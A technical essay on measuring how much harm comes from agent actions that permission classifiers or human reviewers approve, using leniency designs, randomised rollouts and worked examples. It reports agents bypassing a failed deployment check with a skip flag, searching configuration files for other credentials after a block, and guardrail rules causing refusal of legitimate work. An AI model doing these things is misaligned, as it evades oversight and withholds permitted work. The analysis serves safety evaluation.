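Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers avoids both problems because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. However, none of the dangerous commands ran, so the study compares how strict the testers and the classifier were but doesn't record the effects of their approvals.

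### Where comparable actions could come from

To get a credible estimate, a company has to find or create a situation in which something other than the user's choice determines who approves an action. The table ranks four possibilities from most to least trustworthy.

| Source of differences | What must be held fixed | Actions it informs about |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised classifier versions or thresholds | The agent's model, the permission rules and the dates | Those that reach the classifier and that the versions decide differently |
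| Reviewers who share a queue | The type of action and when it arrived | Those that reach the queue and that reviewers decide differently |
| Claude Code's change of default in August 2026 | Trends in models, users and tasks | Those of users on the affected plans who had not set their own default |
| Products or teams with different safeguards | Nearly everything, including users, tasks and models | None reliably |

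### Randomised rollouts

Software companies often release a new version to some users before others. If a company randomly chooses who gets a new classifier first, the rollout is an experiment. The company could also keep one classifier and randomly assign sessions a stricter or looser threshold. The results would then apply to actions with scores between the two thresholds. They wouldn't cover actions that never reach the classifier.

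*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised rollout that Alibaba ran in its customer service. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days in August 2024, only workers in the treatment group had an AI agent that could handle eligible chats under their supervision. Alibaba began giving the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended. A company could test two approval thresholds in the same way, with a short delay before everyone gets the new one.

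A staged release without a random draw is much weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic has been moving the review of actions in auto mode from separate classifier requests to its own servers. In interactive terminal sessions, server-side review required a later version of Claude Code for Enterprise customers than for individual and Team subscribers. Sessions with server-side review therefore differed from the rest in plan type and in how promptly the user had updated.

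Users may also switch away from the approver they were assigned. In Claude Code, they can change the permission mode mid-session, and recent versions let them choose the classifier model. To correct for this, researchers can compare sessions by the approver originally assigned, even if the user later switched. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) handles the same problem in a study of an AI assistant that Alibaba gave to randomly chosen service workers, who didn't always use it. The paper uses access to the assistant as an instrument for actual use, so the result applies to workers who used it more because they had access.

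Suppose a company randomly gives half its sessions the lenient classifier, and users in 40% of those sessions switch to the strict one. If switching is unrelated to risk, the lenient half will have 420 more approvals and 21 more harms per 10,000 actions than the strict half, instead of the 700 and 35 it would have if nobody switched. The ratio of extra harms to extra approvals is 5% either way. If users switch mainly when their work is dangerous, the ratio will be lower than 5%, but it will be correct for the marginal actions in sessions where users kept the lenient classifier. Comparing sessions by the classifier users ended up with, rather than the one they were assigned, would count the dangerous work under the strict classifier and make the lenient one look safer than it is.

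### Shared review queues

Hired reviewers who take actions from a shared queue can get comparable work even if nobody randomizes the assignments. According to *Leniency Designs*, many specialist groups at the US patent office allocate applications by the last digit of the serial number, while others give each new application to the first examiner who is free. Neither rule depends on an application's merits. But the office first sorts applications by technology, so researchers have to compare examiners within the same group and year. *Leniency Designs* calls such adjustments *necessary controls* because the comparison isn't credible without them.

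An analyst studying a queue of agent actions would usually need to control for the type of action and the shift. If only senior reviewers handle database commands, the analyst has to compare senior reviewers with each other. A first-come, first-served rule may give careless reviewers more actions than careful ones, because they finish sooner. That does no harm as long as the extra actions are of the same kind. Letting reviewers see what is waiting and choose is a problem, because a cautious reviewer might leave the alarming requests to someone else.

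The result applies only to actions that reach the reviewers' queue. If a classifier decides 9,800 of every 10,000 actions by itself and sends the other 200 to reviewers, we can't use differences between the reviewers to estimate what would have happened if the classifier had allowed the actions it blocked.

Even when there are many reviewers, they may not see comparable work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how people review pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, from several coding agents. Approval rates rose over time, with the largest rise, 9.1 percentage points, among reviewers of Copilot's code. But Copilot's reviewers were also a larger and more varied group, so the paper warns against attributing the difference to the agent. Although 108 people had reviewed code from at least two agents, only one or two reviewer-agent pairs overlapped enough for a direct comparison.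 A company in which each reviewer mostly handles one team's agent would have the same problem. The rise in approval rates, possibly due to approval fatigue, is also a reason to compare reviewers over the same period.

In Alibaba's customer service, many workers supervise the same AI agent, as a leniency design requires. But the experiment there randomised which workers had the agent. A leniency design would also need a rule that sends comparable chats to different supervisors.

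### The August 2026 change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. For many people, a classifier began approving actions they had previously approved themselves, though they hadn't asked for the change. Users who had set another default might see a one-time question about switching. Nothing changed for users with a pinned default. Enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to opt in at that stage.

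An analyst could compare the affected plans before and after August 14, but other things were changing too. A new version of the agent's model might make fewer mistakes, or new users might bring easier tasks. The usual solution is to subtract the change over the same period in a group that the new default didn't affect, which economists call *difference-in-differences*. Here that group could be Enterprise customers:

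harm rate = (change in harm on affected plans − change in harm on Enterprise) / (change in approvals on affected plans − change in approvals on Enterprise)

Suppose harms per 10,000 proposed actions fall from 40 to 22 on the affected plans while approvals fall from 9,700 to 9,500. On Enterprise, harms fall from 30 to 26 and approvals stay at 9,600. Then the estimate is

(−18 − (−4)) / (−200 − 0) = 7%

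Comparing only the affected plans before and after the change would give 18 / 200 = 9%, because four of the 18 harms would have disappeared without the new default. The 7% estimate is right only if, without the new default, harm and approvals would have changed by the same amounts on all plans. An analyst can check whether they did so in the months before August. But the plans could still diverge later, for instance if companies and individual subscribers react differently to a new model.

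The analyst also has to avoid comparing people who moved to auto mode with people on the same plan who kept another setting, because users' own choices would then affect the comparison again. Including everyone on the affected plans is safer, as is grouping users by their settings before August 7, when Anthropic announced the change. The estimate applies to people who had not changed the default setting. It is of little use for the quarter of sessions that started with checks turned off, because those users had chosen that setting and many would have kept it.

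Even among the people who moved, the change affected which actions were reviewed as well as which approver reviewed them. Auto mode does not apply allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so some commands that had run without review now went to the classifier. The marginal actions therefore include some that no person would have reviewed under the old default.

The comparison group no longer exists because, according to Anthropic, auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Organisations configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode, but their work is probably too different from other customers' work for a good comparison.

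Interruptions to auto mode might provide a cleaner comparison. Anthropic sometimes turns auto mode off temporarily from its servers. Sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual, and once a session detects that auto mode is off, it stays off for the rest of that session. If an interruption is unrelated to what users are doing, sessions that begin during it should resemble those that began an hour earlier. But there may be few such sessions, and the fault or attack that led Anthropic to turn off auto mode could itself affect how much harm agents' actions cause.

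### Products with different safeguards

Coding agents differ widely in what they allow by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their built-in tools change files in the project directory without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask first. The six products may look like strict and lenient approvers that could be compared by how much damage each does.

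Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including 97 about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor. These counts aren't harm rates, because they depend on how many people use each product and how readily they report problems. The products also run on different models and have different users, so even accurate harm rates wouldn't isolate the effect of asking before acting.

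In 80 of the reports (28%), the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid frequent prompts. That share is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off, but the similarity is weak evidence that turning them off adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and 83 of them describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Such reports are more useful for finding types of action to study, such as deletions outside the project directory, than for estimating how often those actions do harm.

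### Two experiments on approval conditions

Researchers can also keep the actions the same and vary the conditions under which people approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

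Participants in one group approved or denied every action themselves. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). When overreach came up for approval, participants approved it 40.3% of the time in the first group, 46.1% in the second and 66.8% in the third.

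Yan warns that the last figure isn't comparable with the other two. People who wrote rules saw a prompt for a category only if they had chosen "ask" for it. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". The ten who chose "never" didn't see the prompt, so the approval rate for private information comes from people who were more open to such access.

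A better measure counts all seven overreach actions for every participant, whether a prompt or a rule decided them. In the group with rules, 133 of 245 ran after a prompt and another 15 ran automatically, so the group's leniency towards overreach was

(133 + 15) / 245 = 60.4%

The figures for the other two groups remain 40.3% and 46.1% because every participant in those groups ruled on all seven actions. The users' own rules still led to more overreach, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the approval rates. When users have different rules for which actions reach an approver, an analyst of agent logs could make the same mistake by calculating leniency only from those actions.

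Yan first assigned participants to three groups at random, then recruited more people for only the third group, which used rules. This could bias the comparison if the later recruits differed from the rest. They didn't create the result, though, because the rules group also blocked less overreach than the group that approved everything by hand in the original randomised sample. The gap was 25.0 percentage points in that sample, which had only 16 people with rules, and 20.1 points in the full sample.

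In the other experiment, people saw different amounts of information about the same kinds of request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each used one of four interfaces to rule on six harmless and six malicious requests. The first interface showed only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence, for example that an attachment contained data the user had said not to send.

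| Interface | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 176 of 240 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 160 of 240 |
| Instructions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 144 of 240 |
| Organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 132 of 240 |

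The researchers knew which requests were malicious, so the leniency formula can be tried on these data with maliciousness in place of harm. The short description led to 44 more approvals than the interface organised by consequence, and 37 of those (84%) were malicious. The interface organised by consequence therefore made people stricter mainly about malicious requests.

The 84% depends heavily on the mix of requests, half of which were malicious. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 actions were malicious, and people responded to each kind as they did in the experiment. The better interface would stop about 15 more malicious actions and 580 more harmless ones, so only 2.6% of the marginal actions would be malicious. An experiment with a prepared set of dangerous requests therefore can't measure the marginal harm rate for a company's ordinary traffic, however well it assigns the participants.

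The experiment is also small, with 20 volunteers per interface, so a few unusually cautious ones could shift the results. Hossain and colleagues don't say that they assigned the volunteers to interfaces at random. The adjusted difference in malicious approvals between the third and fourth interfaces was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the fourth, with a plausible range from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it.

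### Checking for balance

If assignment is as good as random, strict and lenient approvers should receive similar actions. A *balance test* checks this for characteristics that were fixed before the approver got the action. French and Song ran one on disability judges, and *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applies the same idea to judges who order treatment, comparing cases from the same court and period. With random assignment, a case's characteristics may predict the decision but shouldn't predict which judge gets the case.

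*Leniency Designs* recommends putting each characteristic into the leniency formula in place of the outcome, because the result then shows how much an imbalance could matter. Suppose 400 of the strict approver's 10,000 actions touch a production system, compared with 470 of the lenient approver's. The formula gives

(470 − 400) / 700 = 0.10

If actions on production systems are five percentage points more likely to do harm than others, this imbalance adds 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points to the estimated harm rate, so an estimate of 5% should be 4.5%. In the patent data, seven of the eight characteristics showed no significant imbalance. For example, the result for earlier venture capital funding was −0.024, with a standard error of 0.035.

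When there are many approvers, two common checks for random assignment can mislead. Regressing each characteristic of the actions on the approvers' measured leniency may produce correlations that come only from how the analyst constructed the leniency measure. The standard joint test of whether a characteristic differs between approvers also isn't valid. *Leniency Designs* instead uses an estimator that leaves each case out when measuring the leniency of that case's examiner.

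Perfect balance is unlikely for differences that nobody randomised, such as the change of default. *Evaluating A Key Instrumental Variable Assumption Using Randomization Tests* (2019) tests whether the instrument is at least closer to random than the decision itself. It combines all the characteristics into one measure of imbalance, then compares the observed values with those from many simulated assignments. Passing this test isn't enough for a leniency estimate, because the formula still divides any remaining imbalance by a small difference in approval rates, which magnifies it.

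For agent actions, the most important characteristics to test are the task, the tool, the agent's model version and the user's experience. Model version matters because a new model may be released in the same week as a new classifier. Experience is easy to measure as the number of sessions a user completed before the assignment.

A test of random assignment should compare only characteristics that the approver could not have influenced. This is harder for agents than for court cases because agents retry after blocks, so the later actions a strict approver reviews may include more retries even if assignment was random. The test should therefore use the task as the user first stated it, the settings at the start and the first proposed action. If the company assigns whole sessions to approvers, the test must also treat the session as the unit.

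When a test fails, the analyst can restrict the comparison to more similar actions, but this quickly reduces the usable data. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) compared Philadelphia judges within narrow parts of the hearing calendar. The narrower groups were better balanced, though still only moderately, and in one version only 28.6% of eligible cases were usable. Judges' leniency predicted decisions strongly enough by the usual standard in just three of 14 specifications. An analyst who compares only actions with the same tool, model version, hour and level of user experience could likewise find that most groups contain a single approver.

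A balance test compares only recorded characteristics, so it can't rule out differences in unrecorded ones. If reviewers choose their own work from a queue, they may avoid requests that alarm them, even when those requests look the same in the log as the ones they take. Assigning requests at random protects against this, and a balance test then mainly checks that the company carried out the random assignment correctly.

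## Does an approver affect outcomes in other ways than by approving or blocking?

Random assignment gives strict and lenient approvers similar actions, but the approvers may still treat those actions differently in ways that affect harm. The exclusion restriction rules this out. Let Y(d, z) be the harm that follows when approver z makes decision d, with d = 1 for approval and d = 0 for a block. The restriction is then

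Y(d, strict) = Y(d, lenient), for d = 0 and d = 1

*Leniency Designs* considers it plausible that patent examiners affect a firm's later inventions only through their narrow rulings on its applications. This would be doubtful if examiners also gave firms advice. Approvers of agent actions often do give advice, because many refusals come with a reason that the agent reads before it tries again.

The leniency formula magnifies small effects that approvers have other than by approving or blocking, just as it magnifies uneven assignment. In the running example, if the lenient approver adds one harm per 1,000 proposed actions in some other way, the estimate rises by 1.4 percentage points, because the formula divides by the 0.07 difference in leniency.

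### Harm that follows a block

A blocked action does no harm, but the agent usually carries on with the task and may find a worse way to do it. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of such behavior, a deployment command failed a check and the agent retried with a flag that skipped the check. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Ordinary errors triggered both cases, but a refusal could have the same effect.

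Suppose 2% of the marginal actions that the strict approver blocks lead to a harmful substitute. These substitutes account for 14 of the 18 harms in the strict approver's log. The true harm rate of the marginal actions is then 7%, but the formula gives 5%.

| Source of harm | Strict approver | Lenient approver | Difference | Per marginal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions approved at the first attempt | 2 | 51 | 49 | 7% |
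| Substitutes after a block | 16 | 2 | −14 | −2% |
| All harms | 18 | 53 | 35 | 5% |

Each approver's log includes two harms that followed always-blocked actions, and these cancel out.

The 5% is the harm from running the marginal actions minus the harm from what the agent does when it can't run them. A company choosing between the two approvers needs this figure because it measures the net harm that strictness prevents. The 7% is more useful for judging how well the strict approver recognises danger. If the substitutes do more harm than the original actions, the net figure can be negative even when monotonicity holds.

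The harm that follows a block is observable, unlike the harm the blocked action might have done. But a log lists the agent's substitute action as just another approved action, so the analyst has to link it to the block that prompted it. The analyst can then apply the leniency formula to each row of the table separately. If the lenient approver is a classifier, the analyst could also use its shadow decisions on the strict approver's actions to identify the marginal blocks and follow those cases directly.

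Sometimes the agent gets a blocked action approved later. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, includes harmless episodes in which a guardrail called Policy-Guard blocked 374 calls. The task authorised 322 of these calls. Policy-Guard approved 175 of the 322 later in the same episode, after the agent had completed a step such as getting explicit confirmation, and never approved the other 147.

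Counting only the first decision would make the marginal actions look too safe. Suppose 200 of the 700 marginal actions that the strict approver blocks run later anyway, and ten of them do harm. The difference in harms between the approvers falls from 35 to 25, and dividing by 700 gives 3.6%. The adjustment from the disability studies counts whether an action eventually ran, so it divides by the 500 blocked actions that never ran, which gives 5%.

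That adjustment assumes an action is as dangerous on the second attempt as on the first. If confirmation made all 200 delayed actions harmless, the gap would stay at 35 harms and the adjusted formula would give 35 / 500 = 7%, which is too high. An analyst should therefore treat "approved after confirmation" as a separate outcome from "approved at once".

Blocks also differ in how much they disrupt the agent's work. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to a single retry. In *TACT-Bench*, though, the 147 authorised calls that Policy-Guard never approved occurred in 101 episodes, and the agent failed its task in 100 of them.

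### Explanations and bare refusals

Two approvers can block the same action and still have different effects because they word their refusals differently. Sankar and colleagues tested this with LeanGuard, the guardrail that checks tool calls against written rules. Under the same rules, the agent in one condition learned only that its call hadn't run, while in another it also got the violated rule and a hint, such as an instruction to ask the customer for confirmation.

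| | No guardrail | Explanation | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Distinct actions refused | – | 526 | 620 |
| Blocked calls, including repeats | – | 719 | 983 |
| Refused actions carried out later | – | 48 (9.1%) | 34 (5.5%) |

Agents completed fewer tasks with bare refusals than with no guardrail, and this drop is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The smaller drop for refusals with explanations could be chance (p = 0.21), as could the 2.0-point difference between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13). There is stronger evidence that explanations help agents meet the missing requirement and carry out the action properly (p = 0.02).

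Explanations raised task completion for four of the five models, but the largest model completed fewer tasks with explanations (71.2%) than with bare refusals (75.9%). This drop may be noise, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model completed only with bare refusals, it received no refusals in the run with explanations.

Explaining refusals didn't clearly reduce harm. A model acting as judge found a policy violation in 6.5% of episodes with explanations and 5.6% of those with bare refusals, a difference that chance could easily explain. An agent that recovers from a refusal gets more done, and some of what it does may be harmful.

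Differences in how strict and lenient approvers refuse can distort the estimate from a leniency design. Suppose the marginal actions have a true harm rate of 7%, and a harmful substitute follows 2% of bare refusals but only 1% of explained ones. The formula gives 5% if both approvers give bare refusals and 6% if both explain. If only the strict approver explains, it gives 6.4%, which is higher than either, because the 300 always-blocked actions no longer cancel out and lead to six harms under the lenient approver but three under the strict one.

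Products differ in what they tell an agent when they block an action. Auto mode refuses and tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. When the current mode forbids an action, the software described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tells the agent that it may try other tools. That wording could lead the agent to attempt more substitutes for blocked actions, though the paper doesn't measure this.

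Instructions can also change an agent's behavior when nobody blocks anything. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) put written rules drawn from 461 past failures into Claude Code's context, without intercepting any calls. On 100 tasks, each with a step designed to provoke misbehavior, the share of runs with abnormal actions fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without the rules. If a company gives such rules only to agents under its strict approver, the leniency formula will count harm prevented by the rules as harm prevented by the approver's blocks.

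### Later actions in the same session

By the tenth action of a session, the agent's situation depends on how the approver handled the first nine. So even if the strict and lenient approvers started with similar sessions, they are no longer reviewing similar actions.

Within a single guardrail, an early step can change which calls reach a later one. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined AttriGuard, which lets some calls through automatically and reviews the rest. AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. Across all calls, it blocked a smaller share of unauthorised calls (36%) than authorised ones (47%), because a larger share of the unauthorised calls had passed automatically. The overall difference could be due to chance, but the example shows that a later step's block rates can be misleading on their own.

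Retries cause a similar problem. Suppose the strict approver's 1,000 blocks lead to 600 repeat attempts, roughly the ratio under LeanGuard's bare refusals, and the approver blocks all of them. If the analyst counts every attempt as a new action, the strict approver's approval rate falls from 90% to 84.9%. The formula then gives

(53/10,000 − 18/10,600) / (0.970 − 0.849) = 3.0%

although the marginal actions and their harms haven't changed.

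The simplest solution is to analyse only the first action in each session that reaches an approver. No earlier decision can have affected it, so random assignment makes it comparable across approvers. The outcome should be the harm from that action alone, because harm later in the session also depends on the approver's later decisions. Analysing the first *blocked* action instead would make the actions less comparable, because strict approvers block earlier and for different reasons.

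Using only first actions discards most of the data. If the example's 10,000 actions per approver came from 1,000 sessions of ten actions, each approver would have only 1,000 first actions. At the same rates, the two approvers would differ by 3.5 harms instead of 35. First actions may also be unusually safe, because agents often begin by reading files and make changes later.

Alternatively, the company can compare whole sessions. The lenient approver's 1,000 sessions had 53 harms and the strict approver's had 18, so assigning the lenient approver adds 35 harms per 1,000 sessions. This difference includes retries, substitutes and all other effects of the approver's decisions, so it is the right comparison for choosing an approver. It is harder to convert into a harm rate for marginal actions, because the approver changes both how many actions run and which ones the agent proposes. *One Instrument,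 Many Treatments* studies the same difficulty in school lotteries, where winning a charter school place can affect both how long a student attends a charter school and which type they attend.

Companies that can control how approvers are assigned have two better options. They can pick the approver at random for each action, so that earlier events in the session don't affect who reviews it, and then use every action to estimate the harm that actions do directly. Or they can randomise the approver only for the first reviewed action and send the rest of every session to the same approver. Any difference in harm over the whole session then comes from that first decision, and includes harm from any substitute action the agent took because of it.

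### Who notices the harm

A reviewer who reads commands closely may block more of them and also notice more of the damage that the approved ones do. Stricter reviewers would then record more of the harm that occurs, and lenient reviewers would look safer than they are.

Suppose the company learns of all 18 harms under the strict approver but only 37 of the 53 under the lenient one. The estimate falls from 5% to

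(37 − 18) / 700 = 2.7%

If the company learned of only 18 of the harms in the lenient approver's sessions, the marginal actions would appear harmless. Missing the same share of harms under both approvers would be less serious, because it would lower the estimate only by that share. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if managers investigate the lenient approver's sessions more thoroughly because they trust that approver less.

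Independent reviewers help only if they can't tell which approver handled the session. Dai and Wang had three people assess all 600 runs in their test, and the three agreed closely before discussing their differences. But the guardrail's instructions appeared in the record, so the reviewers could see which runs were guarded. They might all have been more forgiving of those runs, and their agreement doesn't rule that out.

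Automatic checks of what changed avoid some of this. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) includes 45 computer tasks with a tempting unsafe shortcut, such as clearing a whole browsing history when the user asked to clear only the YouTube entries. After each run, a program checks files, permissions and settings for specified damage, using the same check whether or not a guardrail was present. A company could run similar checks after every session for damage that it can specify in advance. For other damage, it could hide the approver's identity and messages from the people who review incidents.

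### When the approver changes partway through

When auto mode refuses three times in a row or twenty times in a session, the user takes over. If the agent is running in the background with no user available, the process ends instead. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail with a similar limit, which allows a set number of retries, then permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

Strict approvers reach these limits more often. Suppose each refusal has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. A quarter of first refusals would then become three in a row, which triggers a handover. If the strict approver's 1,000 blocks and the lenient approver's 300 are all first refusals, the strict approver causes 250 handovers and the lenient one 75.

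The user who takes over may be much more lenient than the classifier. In Anthropic's test, people refused a clearly dangerous command far less often than auto mode did. A session that starts under a strict classifier could therefore end under a more lenient approver than a session that stays with the lenient classifier. Excluding sessions with a handover wouldn't solve this, because it would remove more of the difficult sessions from the strict group than from the lenient group.

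Ending the run creates the opposite distortion, since a terminated agent does no further harm and no further work. In the *OSGUARD* test, the guardrail allowed two retries after a refusal before ending the run. Two of the 45 runs ended this way. Without the guardrail, one of these tasks had finished unsafely and the other safely. The guardrail turned one other unsafe run into a safe one, so half of its reduction in unsafe completions, from 17 to 15, came from stopping the task.

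The company can treat the classifier and its handover rule as one policy and compare harm over whole sessions. To estimate the harm rate of marginal actions, it would do better to use only the first reviewed action in each session, because that action comes before any handover.

### Waiting time as a second treatment

Disability examiners differ in speed as well as leniency, and a slow examiner can reduce employment just by keeping applicants waiting. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) therefore treated waiting time as a second treatment alongside benefits and used the examiner as the instrument for both.

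An analyst can first check whether strict and lenient approvers also differ in speed. *Leniency Designs* suggests putting review time into the leniency formula in place of the outcome. A result far from zero means they do. A delay could cause harm if files change while an agent waits and it then acts on outdated information.

If speed does differ, the analyst can estimate both effects with the equation

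average harm = a + β × (approval rate) + γ × (average wait)

Here β is the harm rate of an additional approval and γ is the harm from each additional second of waiting. Two approvers give only one difference in harm, which can't determine two effects. Estimating both effects requires at least three approvers, whose waiting times must not vary linearly with their leniency.

Take the strict, middle and lenient approvers from the earlier example, with 18, 26 and 53 harms. Suppose the strict and lenient ones take 30 seconds on average and the middle one takes 10. Measuring γ in harms per 10,000 actions, the two comparisons are

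strict to middle: 8 = 400β − 20γ

middle to lenient: 27 = 300β + 20γ

Adding them gives β = 35 / 700 = 5%, and then γ = 0.6. So every marginal action could have the same 5% chance of harm, and each ten seconds of waiting could add six harms per 10,000 actions.

When the calculation left out waiting time, the same data implied that the harm rate rose from 2% to 9% as approvers became more lenient. Both explanations fit the three approvers perfectly. The calculation can separate the two effects only because it assumes that an additional approval is equally dangerous at every level of leniency and that each second of waiting adds the same harm. *Leniency Designs* notes that this remedy generally needs constant effects, or at least effects whose variation is unrelated to who gets the treatment. For agents, the first assumption is hard to accept, because approvers are supposed to let the safest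 actions through first.

A more flexible version replaces the number of seconds with categories, such as blocked, approved quickly and approved slowly. Bhuller and Sigstad (2022), in *2SLS with Multiple Treatments*, worked out when the standard regression gives meaningful estimates in this case if effects vary. It needs two conditions beyond the usual ones:

- *Average conditional monotonicity*: among approvers with the same predicted rate of slow approval, those who approve quickly more often must not, on average, make any given action less likely to get quick approval.
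- *No cross effects*: among approvers with the same predicted rate of quick approval, those who approve slowly more often must not, on average, move any given action into or out of quick approval.

Both conditions must also hold with "quick" and "slow" exchanged. The condition of no cross effects is hard to meet here. Some approvers would approve a harmless file edit at once and others after a minute, but none would block it. For such an edit, any increase in slow approval is a decrease in quick approval, which is a cross effect that the condition forbids. In the running example, both approvers would allow 9,000 of every 10,000 actions, so there could be many such edits. When the condition fails, the estimated effect of quick approval can include some of the effect of slow approval, and can even have the wrong sign.

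### Making approvers differ only in leniency

Preventing differences in speed is easier than adjusting for them. A company comparing two thresholds of one classifier can release every decision after the same delay, send the same refusal message, give both groups of agents the same instructions, and check their sessions for damage in the same way. Retries, substitutes and handovers will still be more common under the stricter threshold, but the additional blocks will then be the cause.

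Human reviewers are harder to standardise. A company can have them choose refusals from a fixed list and have someone else record harm. But a careful reviewer may keep watching after approving an action and stop the agent before it does damage. If the log records these interruptions, the analyst can put them into the leniency formula, as with review time, to see whether strict reviewers intervene more often.

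When differences between approvers can't be measured, the analyst can still calculate how large they would have to be to change a decision. The company might, for example, be willing to loosen its approvals only if the marginal harm rate is 2% or less. The 5% estimate would then mislead it only if at least 21 of the 35 additional harms came from something other than the additional approvals.

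## Do stricter approvers block everything that lenient ones block?

The leniency formula assumes that the strict approver blocks everything the lenient one blocks, and more. Real approvers may not meet this assumption. For example, a strict approver might block almost every deletion but pay little attention to uploads, while a more lenient approver checks where each upload is going. The lenient approver would then block some uploads that the strict one allows.

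By Vytlacil's result, monotonicity means that all approvers rank actions in the same order and differ only in where they stop approving. The ranking doesn't have to be accurate. If all approvers underestimate the danger of the same uploads, monotonicity can still hold, and the formula will still give the right harm rate for the marginal actions.

### Actions that only the lenient approver blocks

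Call an action *reversed* if the strict approver would approve it and the lenient one would block it. Economists call such cases *defiers*. Reversed actions run only under the strict approver, so the formula subtracts the harm they do. If M and R are the shares of marginal and reversed actions, and h(M) and h(R) are their harm rates, the formula gives

estimate = (M × h(M) − R × h(R)) / (M − R)

Reversed actions therefore have a negative weight. The more dangerous they are, the safer the marginal actions appear.

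This can turn the estimate negative. Suppose the two reviewers above each receive 10,000 actions. The strict one blocks 800 deletions that the lenient one would allow, and eight of these would do harm. The lenient one blocks 100 uploads that the strict one would allow, and 15 of these would do harm. The lenient reviewer approves 700 more actions than the strict one, as in the running example, but with seven fewer harms:

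(8 − 15) / 700 = −1%

The true harm rates are 1% for the deletions and 15% for the uploads.

An estimate can also be wrong without looking impossible. If 50 of the 800 deletions would do harm, the formula gives (50 − 15) / 700 = 5%, although the true rate for the deletions is 6.25%. Rearranging the formula shows what the error depends on:

estimate = h(M) + R / (M − R) × (h(M) − h(R))

The estimate is right if the reversed actions are as dangerous as the marginal ones, too low if the reversed actions are more dangerous, and too high if they are safer. The error grows as the approvers get closer in overall leniency, because M − R shrinks.

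### Why approvers rank actions differently

*Leniency Designs* gives two reasons to doubt a shared ranking. One is that decision-makers weigh several criteria. Patent examiners consider whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and probably differ in how much weight they give each. Similarly, one approver of agent actions may care most about whether an action can be undone, and another about whether the user asked for it.

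The other reason is that reviewers differ in skill. *Leniency Designs* reports that in a study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), variation in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. Radiologists who differed only in caution could still rank patients in the same order, but less skilled ones make mistakes that change the order. A reviewer who can't tell dangerous commands from safe ones might block many out of caution and still let more harm through than a skilled colleague who blocks fewer. The formula would then give a negative harm rate, even though both reviewers were trying to block the same things.

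### Average monotonicity

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, proposed a weaker condition for estimates that pool many decision-makers. Under *average monotonicity*, the approvers who would approve a given action must be more lenient, on average, than those who would block it. Some stricter approvers can then approve an action that more lenient ones would block, without any action getting a negative weight in the estimate.

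An action's weight in the pooled estimate is the covariance, across approvers, between their leniency and their decision on that action, divided by the variance of their leniency. With the three approvers from the running example, who approve 90%, 94% and 97% of equal caseloads, the possible disagreements have these weights:

| Who would approve the action | Average leniency of those who approve | Average leniency of those who block | Weight |
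|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and lenient | 95.5% | 90% | 14.9 |
| Lenient only | 97% | 92% | 13.5 |
| Middle only | 94% | 93.5% | 1.4 |
| Strict and lenient | 93.5% | 94% | −1.4 |
| Strict and middle | 92% | 97% | −13.5 |
| Strict only | 90% | 95.5% | −14.9 |

Ordinary monotonicity allows only the first two rows, while average monotonicity also allows the third. The fourth row breaks both conditions, but its weight is so small that a few such actions would barely change the estimate. An action that only the lenient approver blocks has a negative weight almost as large as the positive weight of an ordinary marginal action.

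Average monotonicity depends on which approvers are in the pool. If the middle approver's leniency were 93% instead of 94%, actions that only this approver allows would get a negative weight. With just two approvers, average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity, so it doesn't help a company that compares only a strict and a lenient classifier.

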